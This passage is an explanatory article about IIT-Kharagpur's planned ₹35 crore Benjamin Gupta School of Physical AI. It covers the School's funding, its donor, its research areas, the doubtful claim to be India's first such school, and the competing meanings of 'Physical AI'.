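# IIT-Kharagpur's Benjamin Gupta School of Physical AI

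## What IIT-Kharagpur announced

The Benjamin Gupta School of Physical AI is a school that the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur plans to open at a cost of ₹35 crore, about $3.8 million. The institute announced the plan on 26 October 2026. So far the School consists of a signed agreement, a budget and a list of research areas. "Physical AI" is a loose name for artificial intelligence that senses, models or acts on the physical world, such as the software in a robot arm or a driverless car, or a program that predicts when a turbine blade will crack.

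The IITs are 23 public engineering institutes that India created by Act of Parliament. They award their own degrees and pick most of their undergraduates through a highly competitive national exam. IIT-Kharagpur is the oldest, according to the Bengali daily Bartaman Patrika's *দেশের প্রথম ফিজিক্যাল এআই স্কুল গড়ছে খড়্গপুর আইআইটি* (2026). It opened in 1951 in Kharagpur, a town in West Bengal about 120 kilometres west of Kolkata, on the site of a colonial detention camp for freedom fighters. Prime Minister Narendra Modi recalled that history at the institute's 75th anniversary in November 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *PM Modi Unveils Commemorative Coin At IIT Kharagpur's 75th Anniversary*.

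Almost everything known about the School comes from a single statement by the institute. The Press Trust of India, a national news agency, turned it into a short report the same day, and newspapers ran the agency's text. The fullest version is Business Standard's *IIT-Kharagpur to set up India's first dedicated school of Physical AI* (2026). Free Press Journal's *IIT Kharagpur To Establish India's First Physical AI School* has the same wording a day later. Several outlets have therefore repeated the claim that the School is India's first without confirming it. There is reason to doubt it, since another IIT, at Banaras Hindu University in Varanasi, has a web page for its own school, IIT BHU's *School of Physical AI*.

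### The agreement and the money

The institute signed a memorandum of understanding with its former student Vinod Gupta and the IITKGP Foundation USA, a charity through which graduates in the United States give to the institute. A crore is ten million, so ₹35 crore is 350 million rupees. Business Standard gives figures for two of the three contributions and attributes "the remaining amount" to the institute, which is ₹12.5 crore by subtraction.

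| Contributor | ₹ crore | US dollars (approx.) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinod Gupta's family | 12.5 | $1.36 million | 36% |
| An anonymous alumnus | 10 | $1.09 million | 29% |
| IIT-Kharagpur | 12.5 | $1.36 million | 36% |
| Total | 35 | $3.80 million | |

The dollar figures use a rate of 92 rupees to the dollar, implied by another gift to the institute a few weeks later. Free Press Journal's *'This Will Help Implement PM Modi’s Vision'* reports that Google promised $5 million, or about ₹46 crore.

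The School is named after Gupta, but the family is paying only a little over a third of the ₹35 crore, and the institute is contributing the same amount, ₹12.5 crore. IITs rely largely on central government grants, so part of the institute's share may well be public money. The institute has not said whether its share is new spending. The School will house the Department of Artificial Intelligence, which already runs a degree, and money already budgeted for that department's rooms or equipment could count towards the ₹12.5 crore. The institute also has not said whether the ₹35 crore will be spent once, for instance on a building and equipment, or kept as an endowment whose yearly income would pay for staff.

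A memorandum of understanding is a signed record of what the parties mean to do together. Whether it is legally binding depends on its wording and very little on its title. A court can enforce it as a contract if it contains definite promises, each made in return for another, but usually not if it states only a general intention to cooperate.

A promised gift may also be unenforceable, because section 25 of the Indian Contract Act of 1872 makes an agreement void, with a few exceptions, if the person making the promise gets nothing in return. The Calcutta High Court nevertheless enforced a charitable pledge in 1886, in *Kedarnath Bhattacharji v. Gorie Mahomed*. Gorie Mahomed had pledged 100 rupees towards a town hall in Howrah and then declined to pay. The court held him liable because the organisers had hired a contractor, relying on the subscriptions. By that reasoning, a donor would find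 it harder to withdraw a pledge to the School once the institute had relied on it to place orders.

None of this can be applied to the actual memorandum with any confidence, because the Press Trust's report leaves out its terms, including the payment schedule and what happens if one party pulls out. The anonymous alumnus is not among the three named signatories, so the ₹10 crore must rest on some other commitment, perhaps one made through the Foundation.

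### Vinod Gupta and the earlier gifts

Vinod Gupta was born in 1946 in Rampur Maniharan, a small town in Uttar Pradesh, and grew up without electricity. He graduated from IIT-Kharagpur in agricultural engineering in 1967 and left for the United States that year on a scholarship to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. He earned master's degrees there in agricultural engineering and in business.

He made his fortune selling lists of businesses. After university he worked for a maker of mobile homes, which asked him for the names of all the mobile-home dealers in the country. The existing lists were outdated or incomplete, so he ordered all 4,800 Yellow Pages directories then in print and compiled his own. He borrowed $100 from a local bank to mail an offer of the list to other manufacturers, and within three weeks he had received cheques for $22,000 and orders for another $13,000. He founded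 American Business Information in 1972, and by 1986 its databases contained the entire Yellow Pages. The company later became infoUSA and then infoGROUP, and new owners bought it for $680 million in 2010.

Also that year, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, accused Gupta of spending $9.5 million of company funds on himself. He denied the charges and settled without admitting wrongdoing. He paid $7.4 million and accepted a bar on serving as an officer or director of a public company.

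Gupta previously gave IIT-Kharagpur $2 million for a management school, which opened in 1993 as the Vinod Gupta School of Management. Other alumni later added another $2 million. He also gave $1 million for a law school at the institute, the Rajiv Gandhi School of Intellectual Property Law. Both schools are still teaching, which is a fair reason to expect that Gupta and the institute can turn a signed agreement into a working school, though neither earlier school had to equip robotics laboratories. Without adjusting for three decades of inflation, the family's new gift is smaller than Gupta's original gift for the management school.

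The School is named after Gupta's late son Benjamin, who interned at the US State Department and died at 28. Gupta has supported educational causes in his son's name before. In 2013 he helped set up the Benjamin Kane Gupta Fellows Program, which places business students in the State Department, and in 2014 he gave $1 million to George Washington University's law school for a fund that supports students from developing countries.

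### What the School is meant to do

The institute's plan lists seven areas of work, most of which depend on machine learning. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from adjustable numbers that a computer has fitted to data.

A steel beam makes a simple example. An engineer hangs a series of weights x₁, x₂, … xₙ from the beam and measures how far it sags each time, y₁, y₂, … yₙ. The plainest possible model predicts the sag as wx + b, where w and b are the adjustable numbers. Training the model means finding the values of w and b that make the total squared error,

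Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ − b)²,

as small as possible. The result will be good for weights like the ones the engineer tried. For a weight twenty times heavier the formula still returns a neat figure, although the real beam would by then have buckled. Nothing in the sum above rewards the model for respecting the laws of mechanics. It only penalises missing the measurements.

Large modern models are fitted the same way, but with millions or billions of numbers instead of two. An engineer can see at a glance why a model with two numbers gave its answer, but looking at the numbers is little help when there are a billion of them. Engineers call such a model a black box.

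Three of the seven areas relate directly to this problem of fitting data without understanding. Physics-informed machine learning trains a model both to match the data and to obey known physical equations. A digital twin is a computer model of one particular object, such as a bridge or jet engine. Sensors on the object keep the model up to date, and operators use it to make decisions about the object. Scientific AI is the use of AI to make predictions, form hypotheses or choose experiments in science.

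AI-enabled experimentation applies that last idea in the laboratory, where software can pick the next test and machines can carry it out. Intelligent robotics and autonomous systems cover machines that act with little or no human steering. The seventh area, advanced sensing, supplies the others with their data. The institute has not specified what kinds of sensing it means, which could include anything from laser scanners on driverless cars to strain gauges on bridges or monitors at hospital bedsides.

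According to Business Standard, the School plans to focus on reliable, explainable and responsible AI, especially for safety-critical uses, where a failure can injure people or do serious damage. It would teach students, researchers and working professionals from engineering, the physical sciences, the life sciences and medicine. The institute also wants to involve companies, startups, hospitals, research laboratories and partners abroad, but has not named any.

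The institute's director, Suman Chakraborty, argues that AI has already changed how people process information and that its "next great leap" will be in how they understand and engineer the physical world. He wants IIT-Kharagpur to lead that change in India. He also wants professionals to stop treating AI as a black box and to combine algorithmic skill with a grounding in science and their own field.

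The forecast is hard to test, and hopes of national leadership are common on such occasions. The point about training is more substantial. An engineer who knows how steel behaves will distrust the beam model's answer for the enormous weight, while a programmer who has only seen the data may not. Chakraborty's argument supports combining these skills, but it doesn't show that doing so requires a separate school. The institute could teach machine learning in its existing departments or run joint courses between them. The strongest practical reason for a school may be that it gives people from different departments shared equipment and a common base, but the institute has not yet made that case in any detail.

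### The department that already exists

The School is to include the existing Department of Artificial Intelligence, which offers a Bachelor of Technology degree. IIT Kharagpur's undated web page *B.Tech in Artificial Intelligence* describes what students in the program learn.

They begin with a fairly ordinary engineering base of physics, mechanics, electronics, engineering drawing, programming, calculus, linear algebra, probability and data science. The basic AI courses that follow include machine learning, deep learning (training models with many layers of adjustable numbers), optimisation, databases and processing human language. Then there is a long list of newer topics, including reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards), generative AI, interpretable machine learning, and responsible and trustworthy AI. A last group, "AI for X", applies the methods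 to other fields such as manufacturing, economics and earth science.

Some of this is already Physical AI by most definitions. The department offers courses on AI for robotics and on AI for cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery that computers monitor and control, such as a power grid. Its research areas also include robotics, cyber-physical systems and "safe learning". But the page lists no course in digital twins, physics-informed machine learning or automated experiments, although its "AI for X" list ends in "etc." Much of the degree covers language, information retrieval, social networks and images, which are common subjects in digital AI.

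So the School would start with an AI curriculum, some relevant research and students who have taken physics and mechanics, but it would have to add most of what distinguishes Physical AI. The size of this base is unclear because IIT Kharagpur gives neither the yearly intake nor the number of teachers on that page.

### What the institute has not yet settled in public

The institute expects teaching to begin "in the upcoming session", subject to approvals. IITs usually admit undergraduates around July or August, which suggests mid-2027, but the institute has not published a date. It is also unclear which approvals are outstanding. A new degree would normally have to satisfy both the institute's board of governors and its senate. Under the Institutes of Technology Act of 1961, the board decides whether to start a course of study and whether to create academic posts, while the senate, made up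 largely of professors, controls the standard of teaching and examinations.

The School may open within a year, but the Press Trust's report does not name a head or give titles for the degrees. It also gives no number of places or staff, and mentions no building or any timetable beyond the hoped-for start. Someone choosing a course for 2027 could not tell from it whether the School will offer a full degree, a master's programme or short courses for people already in work. Short courses would be much the easiest to have ready in time, and the emphasis on working professionals and "reskilling" suggests that they will be part of the plan.

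No further news of the School seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but the institute has other AI projects. Google's $5 million, which is more than the School's entire budget, is for AI research in Indian languages, agriculture, materials science and education, and for training students and teachers, Free Press Journal reports. On 21 November, after Modi's visit, Chakraborty told a press conference that a four-year AI degree for students from Bengali-medium schools was almost ready. The Hindi news outlet Naya India (2026) describes the degree as part of a planned "outreach course network" for students who do not get through the IIT entrance system. The teaching would keep the necessary technical concepts and explain them in familiar language, rather than simply translate textbooks into difficult Bengali. The institute hopes to start both the degree and the School soon.

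## Whether it is India's first school of Physical AI

According to Business Standard, IIT-Kharagpur says it will establish "India's first dedicated academic school focused on Physical Artificial Intelligence". Most readers would take this to mean that no other Indian institution had such a school, which is probably wrong, because IIT BHU in Varanasi had a School of Physical AI on its website more than two months earlier. But the web page doesn't show that the school was operating, and Kharagpur may still start teaching first.

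### IIT BHU's School of Physical AI

IIT BHU's page was online by 19 August 2026. It describes an interdisciplinary school that will develop robots, autonomous systems and other machines able to perceive, reason, learn and interact with the real world. The text is one short paragraph of aims and doesn't mention courses, staff or an opening date.

IIT (BHU) Varanasi treats its Physical AI school as part of the institute's structure. On 10 September, the main menu of its website listed the school beside four established ones, which cover biochemical engineering, biomedical engineering, materials science and decision science. Lower down, a table gave the head of every department and of those four schools, but had no entry for Physical AI.

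The listing was probably only a few weeks old. On 11 June the Hindi version of the IIT (BHU) Varanasi site still listed four schools in its menu, although that menu may have been out of date. *ALMA Communiqué* (2026), an alumni newsletter from the institute that summer, reports that the institute set up two new centres on 1 July, one for startups and one for sustainability, and that a few more are on the way. It also covers a heritage park and a new campus surveillance facility but does not mention a School of Physical AI. A new school would normally be bigger news than any of these, so the school had probably not formally opened by early August.

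No approval date, staff list or student intake for IIT BHU's school seems to be public, so it isn't possible to establish when the institute approved it or whether it has any staff or students. This is weaker evidence against the school than it sounds, because the institute is slow to confirm its board's minutes. IIT (BHU) Varanasi's *Minutes of the Twenty-Second (22nd) Meeting of the Board of Governors* (2026) cover a meeting on 3 April 2025 and do not mention Physical AI, but the board only confirmed them in February 2026. At that pace, confirmed minutes of a meeting in mid-2026 might not appear until 2027. The minutes also show that the board's chairman approves many things between meetings and the board ratifies them later, so the school may not have had to wait for a full meeting.

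The lack of a head may not mean much either, because a school at IIT (BHU) Varanasi can start under a coordinator from another department and still become a real teaching unit. The director chooses the coordinator who runs a school, as IIT (BHU) Varanasi (2025) explained in a notice about biochemical engineering. According to IIT (BHU) Varanasi, a professor of mechanical engineering runs the school of decision science, which already has a master's degree, with a medal for the top student of 2025.

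Kharagpur has not named a head for its School either. It does have a budget, a signed agreement and a department that already teaches AI, which is more than IIT BHU has made public. This makes Kharagpur's plan better documented, but not earlier.

### What counts as a school

The Institutes of Technology Act of 1961 refers to "departments of teaching" and lets each institute's statutes provide for them. It does not define "school", and the IITs use the word in several ways.

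A department is usually a permanent unit for one discipline, with its own professors, students and degrees. A centre usually forms around a research theme or shared equipment, and often borrows its professors from departments. A school can resemble either, or be a larger unit that contains departments.

IIT BHU's schools are interdisciplinary, and IndiaAI's *IIT-BHU Varanasi*, a page on the government's AI portal, counts them separately from the departments. In practice they work much like small departments. The board's minutes record new professors for the schools of biochemical and biomedical engineering alongside those for ordinary departments, and at the institute's open day in June 2026, the School of Biomedical Engineering won one of the top three prizes in the "Department" category. IIT Bhubaneswar has schools instead of departments. Kharagpur's new School is to house an existing department,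 the Department of Artificial Intelligence.

A unit's title does not reliably show whether it teaches. Kharagpur's Centre of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence, for example, launched a master's degree in 2024. Students take ten theory courses in the first two of its four semesters, according to KGP Chronicle (2024), the institute's news site. "Academic school" presumably means a school that awards its own degrees, but Kharagpur has not said which degrees the School will award, beyond the bachelor's programme that would come with the department.

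### Who has to approve a school and a degree

Creating a school and creating a degree are separate decisions. The board of governors controls staffing and courses, so a school with new staff and courses needs its consent. The senate oversees academic standards and drafts the ordinances on admission and degree requirements, which the board can change or cancel.

In practice, the board may have little to add on the details of teaching. In February 2025, for example, IIT BHU's senate approved changes to the structure of its courses, and in April the board only recorded the decision. The board gave its own approval to senate proposals that involved prizes or payments to examiners.

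If Kharagpur's rules are similar, the institute could open the School fairly quickly by moving the existing department and its degree under the new name. A new degree in Physical AI would need more work, because the senate would have to agree on a syllabus and who could apply.

The memorandum with Vinod Gupta does not replace any of these steps. At IIT BHU, the director approves agreements with foreign institutions and the board records them afterwards, so an agreement can be signed well before the board considers it. Kharagpur said that its programmes still needed approval, but did not say whether its board had approved the School itself. Both schools may therefore have been at a similar formal stage in October 2026, with a name and aims but no publicly confirmed start.

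### Older units that do similar work

Kharagpur has more rivals for the claim to be first if schools doing similar work under other names are counted. One is IIT Kanpur's Wadhwani School of Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Intelligent Systems, which dates from a 2025 agreement with the Wadhwani Foundation, the charity of Indian-American technology entrepreneur Romesh Wadhwani. The foundation says the plan includes a Department of Intelligent Systems and five research centres. The centres would cover robotics, cybersecurity (including the security of cyber-physical systems, or computer-controlled machinery), advanced AI, the development of intelligent systems, and policy and outreach.

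Kanpur's school overlaps a good deal with Kharagpur's plan and came a year earlier. It is organised in much the same way, as a donor-backed school with a department inside it. But it is a general AI school with a robotics centre, so Kharagpur can reasonably say that Kanpur's school is not "dedicated" to Physical AI. The foundation's release describes what the partners intended to build, not how much of it has since opened.

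The Defence Institute of Advanced Technology (DIAT), a university in Pune under the defence ministry, is harder to reconcile with the claim that Kharagpur's school is India's first. DIAT already has a School of Robotics, and robotics is central to Physical AI on almost any definition. The school has its own faculty. The staff page of DIAT's *School of Robotics* lists as a professor R. K. Satapathy, an aerospace engineer who worked on the engines of MiG and Sukhoi fighter jets.

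Kharagpur could argue that robotics and Physical AI are different subjects. A factory arm that repeats one programmed movement is a robot but may involve no AI, while a digital twin of a bridge involves no robot. The distinction is fair, but it carries less weight because Indian institutes already teach the two subjects together. IIT Bhubaneswar, for example, has a master's degree in Robotics and Artificial Intelligence. Its *List of Facult Advisor For M.Tech Programme (2026-27)* (2026) includes the degree alongside others in manufacturing and machine design, with a professor assigned to advise its students.

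Kharagpur itself has worked on AI for machinery for some time. Under a national programme on cyber-physical systems, it set up a separate company, the AI4ICPS I Hub Foundation, to turn laboratory prototypes into products and processes that industry can use at scale. KGP Chronicle's *AI4ICPS Setting Pace for India’s Transition to Smart Industry Hub* argues that AI research had mostly stayed within software and that the hub would bring it into industry. The October announcement makes a very similar case for the School. The hub makes the School look more like an expansion of existing work than a new departure, though it does not contradict the claim to be first, because the hub is not a school.

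The word "dedicated" also fits Kharagpur's own School poorly, because the School would house the whole Department of Artificial Intelligence, whose degree is largely about digital AI. One elective that IIT Kharagpur lists, embedded machine learning, is closer to physical AI, since it usually means running models on small chips inside devices. At least on paper, IIT BHU's school is more dedicated to physical AI than Kharagpur's.

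### Kharagpur's other new AI school

The word "academic" may be there because of another Kharagpur school. On 3 March 2026, less than eight months before the Physical AI announcement, the institute announced the Jyoti Chatterjee School of Digital Engineering, Applied AI and Machine Learning. A donor has committed up to $5 million to it, according to Free Press Journal's *IIT Kharagpur Announces Launch Of School Of Digital Learning, Applied AI* (2026). The first $1 million was due at signing, according to Careers360's *IIT Kharagpur launches of school of digital learning, applied AI, machine learning* (2026).

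Despite its name, the school is mainly a research and development unit. It comes under the Dean of Research and Development, and the trade publication Digital Learning contrasts it with traditional departments, which focus on degrees. Its purpose is to move AI from the laboratory into use. This includes testing AI systems in real conditions, particularly in healthcare, according to Rediff's *IIT Kharagpur to Open School of Digital Learning, AI and Machine Learning* (2026).

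When the institute called the Benjamin Gupta School an "academic school", it may have meant that the School enrols students, unlike the one it had announced in March. That distinction would make sense within Kharagpur, but it does little to separate the School from IIT BHU's new school, because at least one of IIT BHU's older schools has its own degree and the new one may offer one too.

The two Kharagpur schools could also compete for the same work. Both want to bring in companies and hospitals, and both promise responsible AI. A hospital wanting to test a surgical robot could plausibly go to either. The October announcement gives no details on how they would divide such projects or whether they would share laboratories.

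### Where the claim holds

Kharagpur's claim could still prove correct if "first" means the first to open. The announcement is in the future tense, and the institute hopes to start teaching in the next session. If it does so before IIT BHU admits anyone, it will have India's first working school with "Physical AI" in its name, as far as public records show. But neither institute's timetable is public, and the announcement presents the matter as settled.

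The mix of subjects may also be new. IIT BHU's description is mostly about machines that perceive and act. Kharagpur adds physics-informed machine learning, digital twins and experiments run with AI, and none of the other schools described here advertises that whole combination. The difference could matter to a student choosing between them, but it is a weak reason to call the School India's first, since almost any new school is the first to offer its exact list of subjects.

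The claim is false if it means that Kharagpur was the first to announce a school of Physical AI or to use the name, because IIT BHU had done both by August. It is also false if a school of robotics counts, because DIAT has one with professors on staff.

None of this suggests that Kharagpur meant to mislead anyone. IIT BHU seems to have added its school to the website without any publicity, and Kharagpur may well have been talking to its donors before the page appeared. India has more than 1,100 universities, many of them private and quick to open courses in fashionable subjects, so it would be hard for any institute to be sure that no other had opened such a school first. Kharagpur could safely have called the School one of India's first.

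## What "Physical AI" means

Engineers use "Physical AI" in two main senses. In the robotics sense, it is AI that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts through a machine, as a robotaxi does. In the physics sense, it is AI that draws on physical laws and real-world measurements, whether or not it moves anything. A program that predicts when a turbine blade will crack is one example.

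Robotics companies generally use the robotics sense. *What Is Physical AI?*, by the American AI chipmaker NVIDIA, defines the term as technology that lets autonomous machines "perceive, understand, and perform complex actions in the physical world". IIT BHU describes its own school in much the same way.

IIT-Kharagpur's statement adds the physics sense of the term. The institute says conventional AI relies mainly on data, algorithms and digital applications, while Physical AI would understand and interact with the world by "incorporating scientific principles, real-world sensing and intelligent control", Business Standard reports. Taken literally, this definition would exclude programs that only make predictions, but three of the School's seven areas (physics-informed machine learning, digital twins and scientific AI) often produce only predictions. The list of areas is broader than the definition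 and probably a better guide to what the School would teach.

Researchers don't agree on the meaning either. The monograph *Physical AI* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, acknowledges this and proposes a strict version of the robotics sense with four requirements:

- The system's observations must correspond to real quantities or events, such as a temperature or a collision.
- It must have a way to intervene, through its own motors or through commands to other equipment.
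- The results must influence what it does next.
- It must show some ability to infer, predict, plan or adapt, since having sensors and motors does not make a machine intelligent.

On this view, a program that predicts but never acts may be a useful part of a Physical AI system, but it isn't one by itself.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field much more broadly. It divides what it calls physical intelligence into physics-informed AI, AI with a body, and models that generate physically plausible scenes and movements. A model that includes physical equations therefore belongs to the field even if it never controls a machine. This definition is similar to Kharagpur's list, so the institute is not alone in using the term broadly.

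Others broaden the term in different ways. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) includes AI that improves itself by exploring and experimenting in the real world, which would suit Kharagpur's interest in AI-enabled experiments. Jaime Lien, a co-founder of the startup Archetype AI, considers Physical AI broader than robotics because it relies on measurements such as vibration, pressure and temperature, according to AINews' *Archetype AI targets the operational intelligence gap with physical AI*. Her definition requires sensors, but not robots or physics equations.

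### How the term spread

The term entered the research literature in November 2020, when the roboticists Aslan Miriyev and Mirko Kovac published a short commentary on education, proposing the skills that future robot builders would need. In *Skills development in Physical AI could cultivate lifelike intelligent robots*, an Imperial College London news article, Brogan credits them with first defining the term. According to *Physical AI (PAI)*, a page from Empa, the Swiss institute where both worked, their definition covers the theory and making of "physical systems capable of performing tasks typically associated with intelligent organisms".

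Miriyev and Kovac's *Skills for physical artificial intelligence* (2020) is mainly about robot bodies, which Kovac thought had fallen well behind robot "brains". The two researchers wanted universities to combine materials science, mechanical engineering, computer science, biology and chemistry. Kovac imagined researchers growing robots in the laboratory from unconventional materials. Kharagpur's plan also aims to mix disciplines but has little else in common with their proposal. It doesn't mention lifelike robots or new materials, and their five disciplines don't include physics.

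American universities soon used the name more loosely. In April 2023 Purdue University in Indiana announced what it called the nation's first Institute for Physical AI, with plans to recruit 50 academics over five years. Purdue's *Purdue launches nation’s first Institute for Physical AI (IPAI)* lists robotics alongside farm data, transport, manufacturing and the detection of deepfakes. Deepfake detection does not clearly fit either sense of "physical".

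Companies were using "physical AI" in the physics sense by the following spring. Archetype AI launched a model called Newton in April 2024 to interpret signals from radars, microphones, thermometers and other sensors, according to Constellation Research's *Archetype AI raises $13 million in seed funding* (2024).

But NVIDIA made the term famous. In June 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience in Taipei that the next wave of AI would be physical: "AI that understands the laws of physics, AI that can work among us". Caulfield reported the speech for the company in *‘Accelerate Everything,’ NVIDIA CEO Says Ahead of COMPUTEX*. In *Physical AI Must Sense, Think, Act and Optimize*, the car-parts supplier Aptiv credits Huang with popularising the term. Huang's phrase seems to join the two senses, although most of the examples were robots and automated factories. The word "understands"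 is ambiguous, because a model can learn from videos that a dropped cup falls without containing any equation for gravity.

NVIDIA sells computers for training robot software, simulating robots and running them, so it benefits if customers see these as one large new field. Its definition of physical AI has changed. An earlier version, NVIDIA's *What is Physical AI?*, listed cameras alongside robots and self-driving cars, and included systems that produce "insights or actions". The current definition opens with robots and robotaxis, though fixed cameras still appear among its industrial uses.

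The term reached Indian industry soon afterwards. TCS (2025), India's largest IT services company, repeated NVIDIA's prediction that Physical AI would transform manufacturing and logistics industries worth $50 trillion. In July 2026 the circuit-board maker Arduino opened a laboratory at IIT Delhi under the slogan "Physical AI for All", according to India Education Diary's *Arduino Sets Up the Arduino Invention Lab at IIT Delhi* (2026). The IIT BHU and Kharagpur schools followed within four months.

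Indian officials have taken up the term without settling what it includes. India Education Diary's *DST’s ESTIC session discusses transformations in science and innovations with autonomous systems* (2026) reports that the Department of Science and Technology held a conference session in late October on "autonomous systems, physical AI and robotics", a phrase that lists physical AI separately from robotics. In early December S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, described Physical AI as "fundamentally rooted in robotics", according to IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026). If the ministry funded Physical AI on that understanding, Kharagpur's robotics work would be eligible, but its work on physics-informed models might need other funding.

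### Embodied AI, cyber-physical systems and robotics

Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts through a body. The body may be simulated. For example, researchers often train virtual agents to find their way around virtual rooms. An agent that has only run in a simulator is embodied AI but not Physical AI, at least by the Shanghai definition.

Some Physical AI has no single body. A traffic system, for example, could measure queues across a city, change the signals and check whether the queues shrink. Its sensors and signals would be spread over hundreds of junctions. The Shanghai team's real example is a 2022 experiment in which Jonas Degrave and colleagues used reinforcement learning to control the magnets of a tokamak, a machine that holds very hot gas in place for fusion research. The software measured a physical process and acted on it continually, without a robot.

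The term "cyber-physical system" describes how engineers build computer-controlled machinery, including its timing, not how intelligent the machinery is. The software in a car's anti-lock brakes fails if it calculates the right pressure half a second late. Many such systems work well on fixed rules. Engineers can add physical AI when those rules are not enough, for example to predict wear or adapt to a road surface nobody planned for.

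The boundary with ordinary robotics is much less sharp. Yang and colleagues divide the history of robots into three generations. The first, from the 1950s to the 1970s, repeated programmed movements without sensing anything. The second could see or feel but followed fixed if-then rules. The third, since the 2010s, has increasingly learned from experience, and it is the only one that is clearly Physical AI.

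Even so, older robots can adapt a little, as when an industrial arm picks up a part lying slightly out of place. *Physical AI* puts such an arm towards one end of a range, and machines that can work out an unfamiliar task from an instruction or a demonstration towards the other. By that standard, a robotics degree can contain a great deal of Physical AI or almost none, depending on how much its robots have to work out for themselves.

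### What Kharagpur was already doing

Kharagpur was doing much of what it now calls Physical AI before it used the name. Its AI4ICPS hub applies AI to cyber-physical systems, which is close to a definition of Physical AI. The hub received ₹170 crore from the Department of Science and Technology, almost five times the School's budget, according to KGP Chronicle.

The hub planned to develop 32 technologies, including digital twins of tractors and other farm machines, and others for road traffic, wastewater and the condition of buildings and bridges. It also promised research on explainability, trust and safety, which are close to the School's stated aims, and like the School, it meant to train industry professionals. More than 80 academics from across the institute helped set it up, and more than 50 companies were in discussions with it.

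The overlap is far from complete. KGP Chronicle's account of the hub does not mention physics-informed machine learning, self-driving laboratories or robots. Some of the hub's work, such as AI for the courts, text analysis and speech, is not Physical AI in any useful sense. The account also dates from the hub's early days, under a previous director, so it shows what the hub planned but not which of the 32 technologies the hub finished.

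Still, the School would have a good deal to build on if it can use the hub's people, data and equipment. An engineer could, for instance, extend a tractor's digital twin with equations for how soil resists a plough. For Kharagpur's work on digital twins and AI in machinery, "Physical AI" is mostly a new name. The more substantial additions would be in robotics, physics-informed methods and automated experiments.

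### Five hard cases

The two senses disagree about some familiar technologies, and the physics sense has an ambiguity of its own.

| Technology | Robotics sense | Physics sense |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | No, it follows one fixed rule | No, it contains no AI |
| Robotaxi | Yes | Yes, if measurements are enough |
| Weather-forecasting model | No, it only predicts | Yes, if measurements are enough |
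| Chatbot on a phone | No | No |
| Surgical robot steered by a surgeon | No, the surgeon decides | No, unless AI interprets its sensors |

An ordinary thermostat senses the temperature, acts on it and responds to the result, all without anything that deserves the name of intelligence. A learning thermostat is more interesting. It might predict the temperature T of a house using

dT/dt = h·u − k(T − Tₒ),

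where Tₒ is the temperature outside, and u is 1 when the heating is on and 0 when it is off. The number h is how fast the heater warms the house, and k is how quickly heat leaks out. The form of the equation comes from physics, and the thermostat finds h and k from its own readings. Suppose it settles on h = 3°C per hour and k = 0.1 per hour. If it is 15°C inside and stays at 5°C outside, warming the house to 20°C takes about 2.9 hours, so the thermostat should turn on the heating soon after four to have the house ready by seven. This cheap device is Physical AI in both senses, if only just.

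A robotaxi is the standard example of physical AI in the robotics sense. It may also fit the physics sense, depending on whether some of its software uses equations for braking and tyre grip or it learned to drive almost entirely from recordings.

Kharagpur's statement mentions both scientific principles and sensing, but doesn't explain whether a Physical AI system needs both. Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast, released in 2023, learned from about four decades of weather records and contains no equations for the movement of air. It is a very good example of Physical AI if a system only has to learn from measurements of the physical world, but it doesn't qualify if the system must contain physical laws.

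A chatbot can describe how to pick up a glass, but it can't feel the glass begin to slip. Running the chatbot on a phone changes little, even though the phone has a camera and microphone. If the owner lets it control the heating and door locks, it can act on the world, and it starts to look like Physical AI once it checks the results and corrects its mistakes.

The arms of a surgical robot such as the da Vinci copy the movements of a surgeon's hands. The machine is sophisticated, but the surgeon does the perceiving and deciding. NVIDIA's examples of Physical AI include surgical robots that learn to thread needles and make stitches, and these would qualify in the robotics sense. A software update could therefore make an existing robot qualify, perhaps even if the surgeon still controlled it for most of an operation.

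These distinctions determine what students would spend their time on. A course built on the robotics sense needs control theory, computer vision, mechanical design and many hours with real machines. One built on the physics sense needs differential equations, simulation, careful measurement and some depth in one science. Both need machine learning, but a student could master weather models without working on robots.

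Many of the life scientists and doctors whom the School hopes to teach would get more from Physical AI in the physics sense. A doctor might want a model that predicts blood flow, for example, and have no interest in building a robot. But an applicant who has seen NVIDIA's robots may expect mostly robotics. Separate tracks with a shared core would probably serve both groups better than one compulsory programme, which would have to cover each subject thinly.

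### The director's argument

Suma­n Chakraborty's case for the School takes up only a few sentences of the October statement. Laid out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI has transformed how people process information.
2. Its next great leap will be in the physical world.
3. Treating AI as a black box will not be good enough there.
4. Engineers therefore need to know the science of their field as well as algorithms.

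Chakraborty speaks only of moving beyond black boxes, but his conclusion depends on something like the stronger claim.

AI has changed information processing. Deep learning greatly improved speech and image recognition, and later models write text and software. "Transformed" may be too strong a word, since these systems still make confident factual errors, but Physical AI could be worth teaching even if chatbots had been a disappointment.

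The prediction about the next leap is more doubtful. The best evidence for it is that progress in digital AI has begun to carry over to machines. Google's RT-2, a robot model from 2023, was trained on images and text as well as robot demonstrations, which helped it handle unfamiliar situations better. There is also plenty of demand, because factories, farms and power grids have jobs that vary too much for fixed programs.

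But the physical world has been hard for AI for decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that seeing and moving, which people find effortless, are hardest for machines. One reason is that a chatbot can learn from text people have already written, whereas a robot usually needs someone to collect examples with real hardware or build a good simulation. Another is that some physical mistakes, such as spilling a chemical, can't be undone. Physical AI may well advance quickly anyway, but mathematics or computer-based science could advance faster. The School only needs the field to grow, so it doesn't matter much whether physical AI comes next.

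The black-box claim is the most contested part of the argument. Yang and colleagues support it by arguing that learning from data alone does not guarantee physically consistent predictions, a grasp of cause and effect, or reliable behaviour when conditions change. In a simple example, the formula for the steel beam failed for very heavy weights.

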